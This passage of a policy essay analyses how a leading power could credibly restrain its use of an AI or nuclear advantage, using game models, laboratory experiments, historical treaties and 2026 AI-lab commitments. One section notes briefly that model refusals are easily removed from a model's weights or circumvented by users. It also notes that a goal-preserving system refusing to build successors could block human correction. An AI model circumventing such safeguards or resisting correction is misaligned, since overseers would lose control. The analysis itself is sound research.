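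The United States could undo this arrangement by taking the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the follower at about the same time. It could also build enough computing power at home to make the deposit unimportant. The follower would need to check how many chips were abroad, how many the United States had elsewhere, and whether the host could and would destroy the chips it held. If the host had only a 60 percent chance of acting in time, the deposit would have to be worth 13.3 to deter a gain of 8.

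Patell and Guest also mention historical treasures, which AI would not make more abundant. A simpler option would be to return the deposit some years after the United States reached an agreed level of AI, giving the follower time to catch up or negotiate. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept any such arrangement today.

An automatic forfeit would not need a willing host. For example, a device could cut power to important military data centers if it detected an American first strike, a surprise attack meant to prevent retaliation. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

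The device would have to distinguish a real first strike from a false alarm, and the follower might fake a strike to disable its rival. Suppose the device detects a real strike with probability *d* and goes off by mistake with probability *f*. It deters the leader when (*d* − *f*) × *m* is at least *V*, where *m* is the value of the assets at risk and *V* is the leader's gain from striking. If *V* is 8, *d* is 90 percent and *f* is 10 percent, the assets must be worth at least 10, and a leader that keeps its word expects to lose 1 to false alarms. If *f* is 30 percent, the assets must be worth at least 13.3 and the expected loss rises to 4. The leader would then do better to refuse the device and face a war in which it expects to lose 3.

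An emergency override would reduce the damage from false alarms, but the leader might use it to escape punishment. The leader could also build new data centers that the device didn't control, so inspectors would have to look for these as well as check the device.

### Weapons that can only defend

Patell and Guest also discuss Eric Drexler's 1987 idea of active shields, which are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. Such a weapon might fire only after detecting an attack. Its owner could get around the limit by removing it, building ordinary weapons or tricking the sensors into detecting an attack that never happened. The follower would need to verify that the limits were in place and that they covered most of the leader's arsenal. The follower would also have a reason to fool the sensors, since a shield that missed a real attack would not fire.

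Governments already put locks on nuclear weapons to stop individuals from firing them without permission. These locks can be reliable, but the state that owns the weapon also controls the lock. A lock based on the weapon's location would be easier to build and check than one that had to detect whether an attack had occurred. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering the rival's airspace, but it would then be useless for retaliation against that rival.

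The word "defensive" is also hard to define. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises the question of which attacks on an enemy's weapons inside the enemy's own territory would still count as defensive. Even a purely defensive system could help a leader exploit its lead, because a leader that could stop the follower's missiles would have less to fear if it coerced the follower in other ways.

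### AI systems that lack or refuse certain abilities

The United States could instead limit the AI systems themselves, either by keeping them from acquiring dangerous abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons, or by training them to refuse requests to use those abilities. Developers already write model specifications, documents that set out how a system should behave, and these could include respect for other countries' sovereignty.

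Refusals are the easier of the two to undo. Users often find ways around them, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can remove them cheaply. The follower would have to rule out hidden systems and also check that nobody had altered the model since the last inspection. Chips with built-in guarantees might help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) includes an option to let a quorum of states set the chips' rules, but Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several years to develop.

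A guarantee about abilities is harder to reverse but also harder to provide. A system that is good at science in general may make discoveries with military uses, and people could then build the weapons without the system's help. To prevent that, developers might have to give up much of the system's value for peaceful research.

Either guarantee could also lapse when AI systems help build their successors. To prevent this, a system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. But this would require a goal that survived every later change to the system, and people might then be unable to correct a mistake in that goal. Patell and Guest warn that the same method could make bad principles permanent.

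### When partial reassurance is enough

None of these measures looks strong enough to restrain a leader that is certain to gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Patell and Guest think the United States may not need measures that strong, because its rivals have other reasons to doubt that they will be exploited. With the earlier numbers, the follower will attack only if it thinks the chance of being exploited is above 30 percent.

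Suppose the follower thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60 percent chance that it would then use it. The overall risk is about 34 percent, so the follower attacks. If a few modest measures lower the last estimate to 50 percent, the overall risk falls to 28 percent and the follower waits. A follower that expects to catch up may need even less reassurance. If it would lose 6 instead of 10 from temporary domination, it will wait unless the risk is above 50 percent.

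Small penalties can also help when the follower doesn't know how much the leader would gain from domination. A penalty of 5 will stop a leader that would gain 4, even though it won't stop one that would gain 8. This is a good reason to combine several measures, as Patell and Guest recommend.

This argument is convincing as a way to prevent war, but it offers the follower much less protection. The follower still faces a 28 percent chance of losing its independence, and an aggressive leader would be glad to see it wait. The reassurance may not last either. If the follower became sure that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States was about to get it, the overall risk would rise from 28 to 50 percent without any change in American intentions. New limits on secret AI weapons could cause this by suggesting that such weapons were close.

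In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the game above, resilience lowers the penalty needed to deter exploitation, because the leader gains less from exploiting a follower that is harder to dominate. If commitments were mutual, the two sides would not have to decide who is ahead. Both could put up deposits, and only the side that gained a decisive advantage would be tempted to forfeit its own. They would still have to agree on how much a lead might be worth.

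### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader could also give the follower something along the way, so the follower doesn't have to rely on a promise about the distant future. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Stafford and Trager, models two states that gain ordinary AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Any new discovery by the more advanced state may be a transformative breakthrough, which benefits the winner and hurts the loser in every later period. Research can also cause accidents that harm both.

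Under their bargain, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both return to racing.

The follower accepts the bargain only if it is far enough behind to have a poor chance of winning a race. If ordinary discoveries are so valuable that the follower would keep racing however far behind it was, the leader might share its discoveries only when the follower is close enough to be a threat. In one example, the bargain works when the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is only one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather not share.

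Paying the follower can fail where sharing knowledge succeeds. If the leader pays the follower to stop its research but shares no knowledge, the gap keeps growing and the follower's threat to resume racing gets weaker. Eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresees this will start racing before that point, so the leader stops paying even earlier, and the agreement may never begin. This failure is most likely when discoveries come quickly. When discoveries come slowly, payments can last, and they sometimes work where sharing knowledge doesn't. Letting the follower use the leader's AI without learning how it works would probably have the same weakness as payments.

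The bargain can sometimes hold without monitoring. A follower that can do research in secret may still choose not to when the breakthrough is far off or when an accident would be very damaging, especially since an accident would also reveal the secret research. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree that it will share one at fixed intervals. But a leader that has a run of bad luck may have nothing new to share, and the follower can't tell this from cheating.

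Stafford and Trager cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example. Under it, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts focused on banning the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and the final text of 1968 promised cooperation on peaceful uses. Some historians doubt that this was a bargain, since the United States also helped countries outside the treaty. Studies have also found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of them found that joining the treaty made this less likely. A leader that shares AI knowledge would similarly risk helping the follower develop the technology the follower had agreed to give up.

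Lowering the stakes of the race can also undermine the bargain. In the example with a gap of two, the loser of the race loses 4 in every later period. If that loss were only 1, the follower would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would never offer it because it would have too little to lose from a race. A believable limit on exploitation would also reduce this loss, so it could remove the leader's reason to share.

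The bargain does not restrain the leader once it achieves the breakthrough. Stafford and Trager's model ends there and does not cover limits on how the leader uses the new technology. Shared knowledge may have improved the follower's position by then, but the follower can no longer gain leverage by threatening to resume the race. It would have to demand a deposit or some other lasting protection earlier, as one condition of staying out of the race.

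## What laboratory experiments show

Whether a follower demands lasting protection early, and whether a leader grants it, depends on how each side weighs the distant future against an immediate gain. The models assume that both sides weigh these correctly and expect each other to do so. Experiments can test this assumption with people who play for money, and can make the game last longer while holding everything else fixed. Historical evidence can't isolate the effect of a longer future, partly because it is hard to measure how much a past government cared about the future.

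### Bargaining with a rival that is about to get stronger

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested Fearon's claim that a declining party may fight because it can't rely on a rising party's promises. In each period, player A offered an anonymous player B a share of a prize worth one point. If B accepted, they divided the prize and bargained over a new one in the next period. If B refused, each lost 0.2 points and a lottery gave one of them that prize and all later ones. A had a 30 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 70 percent chance from the second period on. Both players knew these odds.

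Seventy-two students took part. For half of them, each match had a 30 percent chance of continuing after every period, and for the other half the chance was 70 percent. By Tingley's formulas, B should have rejected every offer when the chance was 70 percent. Rejecting the first offer was worth 2.13 points to B. Accepting it was worth only 1.56 points even if A gave up the whole first prize, because B could then expect just 0.24 points in each later period. When the chance was 30 percent, B should have accepted any offer of at least 0.73 points.

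Each student played 11 opponents and then went through a second set of 11 matches.

| First-period offers that B rejected | Short future | Long future |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first set of matches | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second set | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first set | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second set | 35% | 61% |

The result for generous offers is the most convincing, because the longer future made B much more likely to reject them. The overall difference appeared only in the second set, and chance alone would produce one that large about 8 percent of the time.

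The results support the direction of the theory's predictions much better than the exact values. The theory predicted that B would reject every offer when the future was long and none when it was short. Part of the error came from player A, whose offers in the short-future matches averaged only 0.63 even in the second set, so B was often right to refuse.

Tingley also ran the long-future version with students in a game theory class, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games that covered how repetition can support cooperation. Students who had heard the lecture made peace no more often than the others. They rejected offers somewhat more often, but this could easily be due to chance.

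### When one victory brings a lasting advantage

In Tingley's experiment, one player was about to become stronger. McBride and Skaperdas (2014) removed that feature in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*. They had 72 students from the University of California, Los Angeles, play in pairs of equal strength, and still found that a longer future led to more conflict.

Each pair competed for 100 points per round, and each player spent 30 on what amounted to arms. At the start of a match, each player chose once whether to split the prize or fight over it. If both chose to split, each kept 20 points in every round. If either chose to fight, the fight destroyed 30 points and a random draw picked the winner. The winner then received all 100 points in every later round and no longer needed arms, while the loser got nothing.

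| Chance of another round | Average points for each player from splitting | Average points for each player from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that stayed at peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Peace was much rarer than the individual choices suggest, because one player could start a fight alone. The order of play had some effect. Students who began with no future and moved to longer ones chose to fight 73 percent of the time when the future was longest, against 57 percent for those who started with the longest future. But both groups fought least when there was no future.

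This is strong evidence that people will fight for a lasting advantage when fighting clearly has the higher expected payoff. It is weaker evidence about trust, because each player made only one choice per match and could work out the better choice without predicting what the other would do.

Much of the incentive to fight came from the cost of arms. By McBride and Skaperdas's formula, fighting is worthwhile when the chance of another round is above one third. If an agreement let each side cut its spending on arms from 30 points to 10, fighting would be worthwhile only when that chance was above 60 percent. An agreement that limited exploitation but left both sides as heavily armed as before would therefore do little to reduce the incentive to end the contest permanently by fighting.

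*The Costs of Conflict*, a later experiment based on this design, questions the assumption that a fight destroys the same amount however well armed the players are. In its underlying theory, cooperation is more likely if the amount destroyed depends on the players' arms.

### Why a longer future usually helps

Most experiments on repeated games have found instead that people cooperate more when another round is more likely. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had students play the prisoner's dilemma with the same chances of another round that McBride and Skaperdas later used. Students cooperated about four times as often when the chance of another round was 75 percent as when the game was played only once.

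The results don't conflict, because a breach has different consequences in the two games. An injured player in the prisoner's dilemma can retaliate in every later round, while a defeated player in McBride and Skaperdas's game never can. When each round has a 75 percent chance of being followed by another, a player who starts a fight in the first round loses 15 points on average in that round. If the match continues, the player earns 200 points on average from the later rounds, compared with 80 from splitting. A longer future increases this advantage, as it does for a leader that could entrench itself.

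In their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016; journal version 2018) pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. They found that the effect of a longer expected future on cooperation depends heavily on players' experience. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 percent increases cooperation at the start of a player's first match from 49 to 62 percent. By the fifteenth match, the same change increases it from 20 to 81 percent.

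In laboratory experiments, people often failed to cooperate even when cooperation could be self-enforcing. At the start of the seventh match, 49 percent cooperated in games where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14 percent in games where it wasn't.

How often players cooperate depends partly on how much they lose by cooperating with someone who defects. Two experiments each gave players an 87.5 percent chance of another round. On a scale where mutual defection gives each player 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1, a player who cooperated alone lost 0.33 in one experiment, and 86 percent of players cooperated at the start of the seventh match. In the other, a lone cooperator lost 3.5 and about a third of players cooperated, although that session had 20 participants.

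Cooperation was an equilibrium in both games. In the first, cooperating was the better choice if there was at least a 5 percent chance that the other player would cooperate until someone defected, rather than always defect. In the second, the chance had to be at least 35 percent. The usual test for a self-enforcing agreement does not capture this difference because it assumes that the other side will comply. Limiting the damage from a single unanswered breach may therefore help two wary rivals start cooperating, even if their agreement already passes the test.

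### Restraint when players can misread each other

In these experiments, each player saw what the other had done. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015, a working paper later published) compared this perfect monitoring with two kinds of unreliable information. The experiment had 206 participants, with 66 to 72 in each treatment, and each match had a 90 percent chance of continuing after every round.

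In the two treatments with unreliable information, players saw a signal of the other's action rather than the action itself, and the signal was wrong 10 percent of the time. With public monitoring, both players saw both signals, so each knew when the other had received a false one. With private monitoring, each saw only the signal about the other player.

Errors like these make permanent punishment wasteful. If two honest players with public signals both stopped cooperating for good after the first bad signal about either of them, a false alarm would end cooperation after about five rounds on average, and they would get only 37 percent of what they could have gained from cooperating.

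In the last four matches of each session, participants cooperated in 46 percent of all rounds with perfect monitoring, 58 percent with public signals and 46 percent with private signals. The last figure is surprising because, in theory, cooperating with private signals requires players to randomize their responses in a complicated way.

Players adapted to noisy signals, whether public or private, by punishing less readily. The most common cooperative strategies punished the first defection when monitoring was perfect but did not punish a single bad signal when it was noisy. After punishment, players with private signals were slower to resume cooperation than players with public signals. In the published version of their study, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduced the harm from noise.

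In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) found similar leniency when errors affected the actions themselves. The computer sometimes carried out the opposite of what a player chose, and the other player saw only the action carried out. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection.

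It is less clear that this restraint was self-enforcing. Many players seemed to use strategies like tit-for-tat, which begins with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. But these strategies were not equilibria in the noisy game, so a player facing one could have gained by behaving differently. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *It's Payback Time* and found that a similar strategy, called Payback, explains most of the behavior that had looked like tit-for-tat. Payback can be an equilibrium, so the players may have been closer to a self-enforcing agreement than the original analysis implied.

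Leniency also has limits as a model for technological rivals. In the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, defecting against a cooperator raised a player's average payoff from 42.2 to 50.2 for one round and lowered the victim's to 11.8, but the victim was just as strong in the next round. With perfect monitoring, a 26 percent chance of another round would have been enough to sustain cooperation, and the players had a 90 percent chance. A follower could reasonably overlook one ambiguous sign of a minor breach, but waiting for a second sign could be fatal if the first might mean that the leader was about to entrench itself.

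Private information also harms cooperation more in larger groups. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which players changed partners every round and didn't see what happened in other pairs. Cooperation failed even in groups small enough for it to be possible in theory. This may be a reason to expect an agreement between two rivals to hold better than one among many.

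### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to combine a lead that can change hands, hidden relative strength, and an agreed limit on using the lead. Tingley's players knew their exact chances of winning, and McBride and Skaperdas's players knew they were equally strong. Aoyagi and colleagues hid the players' conduct from each other, but neither player could gain a lead.

A suitable design could adapt the earlier example in which exploitation gives the leader 8 and the follower 0. Each match would have a 90 percent chance of another round. Restraint would give both players 5, so that their earnings would not reveal who was ahead. A player who broke the limit while behind would become the victim, and restraint would end for the rest of the match. The experiment would vary the turnover probability and what the players knew about their positions. The theory makes these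 predictions:

| Turnover probability | Both know who leads | Neither has any evidence | Each knows only its own strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Exploitation | Restraint possible | Exploitation |
| 0.2 | Restraint possible | Restraint possible | Restraint possible |

The comparisons in the first row would be the most informative. If players who knew only their own strength still held back, the argument that private information destroys restraint would look too pessimistic. If players with no evidence exploited each other, doubt would offer less protection than calculated.

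Half of the pairs could also discuss and write down a limit before they started. This agreement would not change anyone's payoffs, but it might help the players expect restraint from each other. Tingley also suggests testing whether talk alone can ease a commitment problem or whether the players need something costly. With about 70 people in each of the 12 treatments, the experiment would need 840 participants. Paying them $33 each, the average payment in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment, would cost about $28,000, so expense is probably not why the experiment hasn't been run.

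### What students playing for small sums can show

The existing experiments are most useful for showing the direction of an effect. Tingley acknowledges that students may not behave like political leaders, and cites research that found different groups sought different information when making decisions about a conflict. But he sees no clear reason why other people would respond to a longer future in the opposite way. The percentages from the experiments are much less likely to carry over to states.

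A more serious difficulty is that some of the main effects were weak or absent until people had played several matches, whereas two governments may race for a decisive technology only once. The first matches could therefore be the better guide, and they suggest that governments would respond less to the prospect of a longer future than the theory predicts. Tingley thinks instead that real decision makers probably understand repeated dealings better than students do and would act more as the theory predicts. Neither view has been tested on people who have made such decisions.

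The instructions also used neutral language, so the experiments tested responses to incentives without the fear or hostility that real rivals might feel. The players decided alone, while a government has to reconcile officials who want different things.

The small stakes in these experiments are most limiting where the theory depends on the fear of ruin. Students typically earned between $17 and $35 for one or two hours. McBride and Skaperdas gave their students extra points at the start so that nobody could go bankrupt, because people close to bankruptcy may gamble recklessly. This made the results easier to interpret, but it also removed the kind of loss that a follower fears most. A government that could lose its independence might be far more cautious than a student choosing whether to risk 30 points, or far more willing to strike first.

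## What rivals have done with a lead

Governments with far more at stake than students in a laboratory have sometimes held back from using an advantage, but their reasons are harder to determine. The leading government may be keeping an agreement, or it may find exploitation too expensive, lack the strength for it, or think it wrong. Only the first reason is evidence that an agreement can enforce itself.

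| Case | Did people expect the lead to last? | Could rivals check strength? | Could they check conduct? | What ended the restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949 | Guesses ran from about 3 to 20 years | Everyone knew who led, but the number of bombs was secret | They could see any use of a bomb, but not secret work on one | Nothing, because the monopoly ended first |
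| Washington naval limits, 1922–1936 | Yes, if Congress paid for the ships | Mostly, by counting ships | Yes for battleships, less so for the weight of cruisers | Japan gave notice and left |
| Colombia's National Front, 1958–1974 | Yes, one party usually had more voters | Yes, at elections | Yes, because appointments were public | The agreed end date |
| New START, 2011–2026 | Neither side had a clear lead | Largely, while inspections lasted | Largely, while inspections lasted | The treaty expired with no replacement |

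### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It never promised the Soviet Union not to use them, so its restraint must have had causes other than a promise.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its arsenal was weak. It had about 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. In May 1949, when it had many more, a committee of American officers estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to keep its army out of Western Europe.

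President Truman also had moral objections. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, he stopped further atomic bombing without his approval and told his cabinet that killing another 100,000 people was too horrible to think about. It is hard to say how much his scruples mattered later, because a war with the Soviet Union would have been so damaging that he had little reason to start one anyway.

The monopoly was also of limited use for coercion. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but the ones sent to Britain could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade continued for another ten months.

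The main attempt at an agreement was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls later. A UN commission endorsed the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

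Either order left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own program and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. If the plan then collapsed, the Americans would still know how to build them. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed with no way to detect a secret Soviet program.

The Soviet Union also had good reason to think it would soon catch up. It had spies inside the American project, and two of Washington's scientific advisers had said in 1944 that another country could catch up within three or four years. The general in charge of the project thought it might take twenty. The United States did offer some restraint, as the insurance argument predicts. But the prospect of catching up made the Soviet Union less willing to accept terms that would have kept it behind.

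The clearest limit on using the bomb was one that two allies agreed to. In the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use it against anyone without each other's consent. A year later their leaders agreed to keep working together after the war. Congress, unaware of these agreements, passed a law in 1946 that ended most sharing of atomic knowledge. In January 1948 Britain gave up its veto over the use of the bomb in return for a limited exchange of information.

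This episode supports the pessimistic view of shifting power. Britain had contributed scientists and ideas when the United States wanted them, but by 1948 it depended on American aid and had little to withhold. If a promise to a close ally could lapse within five years, a promise to a rival would presumably need much stronger support.

### The Washington naval limits

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and, with few exceptions, to start no new ones for ten years. The American, British and Japanese fleets could be in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The American lead was mostly potential. The United States could afford to outbuild everyone and had begun a program that might have given it the world's strongest fleet.

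Congress did not much want to pay for that program, so some of the restraint would probably have happened without a treaty. But the United States also gave up ships it had largely paid for. In 1924 its navy sank the battleship *Washington*, about three quarters complete, to comply with the limits. This is fairly good evidence that the agreement itself changed what the leader did.

In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because it expected to do even worse in an open race. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Without strong bases there, the American fleet would struggle to fight near Japan. So the treaty limited both the size of a lead and the ability to use it, and Japan could check fairly easily whether new fortifications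 were being built.

Secrets still affected the terms. Japan publicly demanded battleship tonnage equal to 70 percent of America's, but American codebreakers had read telegrams showing that it would settle for 60, so American negotiators held out for 60. One of the codebreakers, Herbert Yardley, published the story in 1931 and gave Japanese opponents of the treaty another grievance.

After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the naval powers competed in ways that the treaty did not restrict or that were hard to measure. They built more cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded its limit of 10,000 tons each. These violations were too minor to threaten any power's fleet, and the battleship limits remained in force despite them. A 1930 treaty limited the number of cruisers in the three largest navies.

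The restraint ended because Japan's aims changed. Officers who resented the inferior ratio gained influence after Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required. Monitoring could not have prevented this. The notice gave the other signatories time to respond, since a battleship took about four years to build. The United States started its first new battleship in October 1937, about a week before Japan started the *Yamato*. But Japan hid the *Yamato*'s size, and at roughly 64,000 tons it was far larger than anything the treaty had allowed.

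In 1940 Congress voted for an enormous expansion of the American fleet. Japanese planners calculated that Japan had about 70 percent of American naval strength in late 1941 and would have only about 30 percent by 1944. The American oil embargo put more immediate pressure on Japan, but this forecast gave it a strong reason to fight sooner rather than later, much as in Powell's model.

### Taking turns in Colombia

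Colombia's National Front is the closest real case to the turnover argument, because the two main parties made turnover certain. From the late 1940s, Liberals and Conservatives fought a civil conflict that killed around 200,000 people, and in 1953 General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla took power. The party leaders then agreed to share government. In 1957, voters approved rules that gave each party half the seats in Congress and half the cabinet posts, and required a two-thirds majority for most laws. An amendment in 1959 made the parties alternate in the presidency until 1974.

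The Liberals usually had more voters, so they gave up more, but they still backed a Conservative for president in 1962. Alfonso López Michelsen, a dissident Liberal, ran against him although it was the Conservatives' turn, and the votes for López Michelsen did not count. The presidency returned to the Liberals in 1966 and to the Conservatives in 1970.

In de Figueiredo's model, the main obstacle is a stronger group that expects to govern most of the time. A fixed schedule removes that obstacle, but only if the stronger group accepts the schedule. The Liberals had reason to accept it. They had lost the presidency in 1946, when they split their vote between two candidates, so they knew that a majority of voters did not guarantee power. They had also just seen how much harm fighting did. This fits Grossman's model at least as well as the insurance argument.

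The arrangement survived although everyone knew when it would end. In theory, a known end date should have unraveled it from the start, but 1974 was not really the last round. The parties expected to go on competing afterward, and in 1968 they agreed to keep dividing the cabinet equally until 1978. After that, the constitution still required the president to give the second party a fair share of posts, and coalition governments lasted until 1986.

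The Colombian case is weaker evidence about technological rivals than it first appears. Colombia had an army, courts and a constitution, and the two parties shared an enemy in Rojas, the general they had removed. They also shut others out of power. When Rojas narrowly lost the presidential election of 1970, many of his supporters believed the government had cheated him, and some of them formed a guerrilla movement named after the election date. Most importantly, a state can't hand over a technological lead on a fixed day the way a president hands over an office. Rivals could at most take turns running a shared project or give each other a veto, as the two-thirds rule did in Colombia.

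### What followed the expiry of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*. The two sides inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, as NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reports. Russia suspended its part in the inspections after invading Ukraine but said it would keep to the limits.

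The numerical limits therefore outlasted the inspections by several years, at least officially. This is less of a problem for the monitoring view than it seems, because with 1,550 warheads on each side, a hundred extra would not let either country disarm the other. A violation could go undetected for a while without much harm. The first few weapons matter far more when neither side has any.

The New START nuclear treaty between Russia and the United States expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its main limits for one more year, but Donald Trump gave no formal reply, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump called the treaty badly negotiated, accused Russia of violating it and said he wanted a better one. Russia announced that neither side was bound any longer. Experts told Reuters that each could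 deploy hundreds of additional warheads within a couple of years.

An informal substitute may have existed for a time. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that they had produced little. A source in its article *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said no talks were taking place and Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

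The two governments blame each other. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva told a Russian state outlet that Washington wanted to be free to use its spare nuclear capacity. The claim is self-serving, but both countries have stored warheads they could load onto existing missiles. Satellites can't show how many warheads a missile in a silo carries, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether either side had gone above the old limit.

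Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and released a "peace declaration". They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and made no arms-control commitments (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way to communicate in a crisis (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*).

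Trump wants China in any new nuclear treaty, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China wants the other two to make large cuts first. The Pentagon expects China to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030, so a treaty based on current numbers would stop it from closing the gap.

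China refused limits that would have kept it behind, as the Soviet Union did in 1946 and Japan did in 1934. An agreement between a leader and a rising follower probably has to promise the follower something better than its current rank, or compensate it for staying there, as Japan's protection in the Pacific did for a time.

### AI commitments that depend on rivals

The main AI commitments of 2026 are much weaker than the naval treaty or New START. Most are about how companies develop their systems, and only one restricts what a state may do with them.

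| Commitment | Does it limit development? | Does it limit the use of a lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised scaling policy, February | Yes, but it requires a pause only if Anthropic is well ahead | No |
| Pledges on embedded evaluators, September | No, but they let outsiders see how companies work | No |
| White House accord, September | Slightly, through internal controls and audits | No |
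| US–China dialogue, September | No | No |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, November | No | Partly, by requiring human involvement in major military actions |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change has a reasonable rationale, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take over.

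Doubt about who is ahead can discourage a party from exploiting a lead, but under a policy like Anthropic's it gives a company a reason to continue. If every company adopted the same rule and none was confident of being well ahead, none would pause, even if they would all have preferred a joint pause. Since AI companies overtake one another so often, the condition for pausing may seldom be met.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with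 authoritarian ones. Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so his proposal, too, depends on keeping a lead.

Anthropic adopted the first step of its CEO's three-step plan on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The two companies' conduct since then is a small test of whether rivals match each other's restraint without an enforcer.

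Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI gives each assessor access to selected material for a particular study, and it described the program as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

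The terms for Apollo Research show how much control OpenAI keeps. A team of six will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can independently establish it. But Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which should make a serious problem harder to hide.

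OpenAI moved in the same direction as Anthropic's pledge, but not as far. The episode is weak evidence about self-enforcement because Anthropic had not made its own pledge depend on OpenAI's and announced no penalty for falling short. Giving evaluators access is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down would be. The harder test will come if the evaluators find a problem that only a costly delay can fix.

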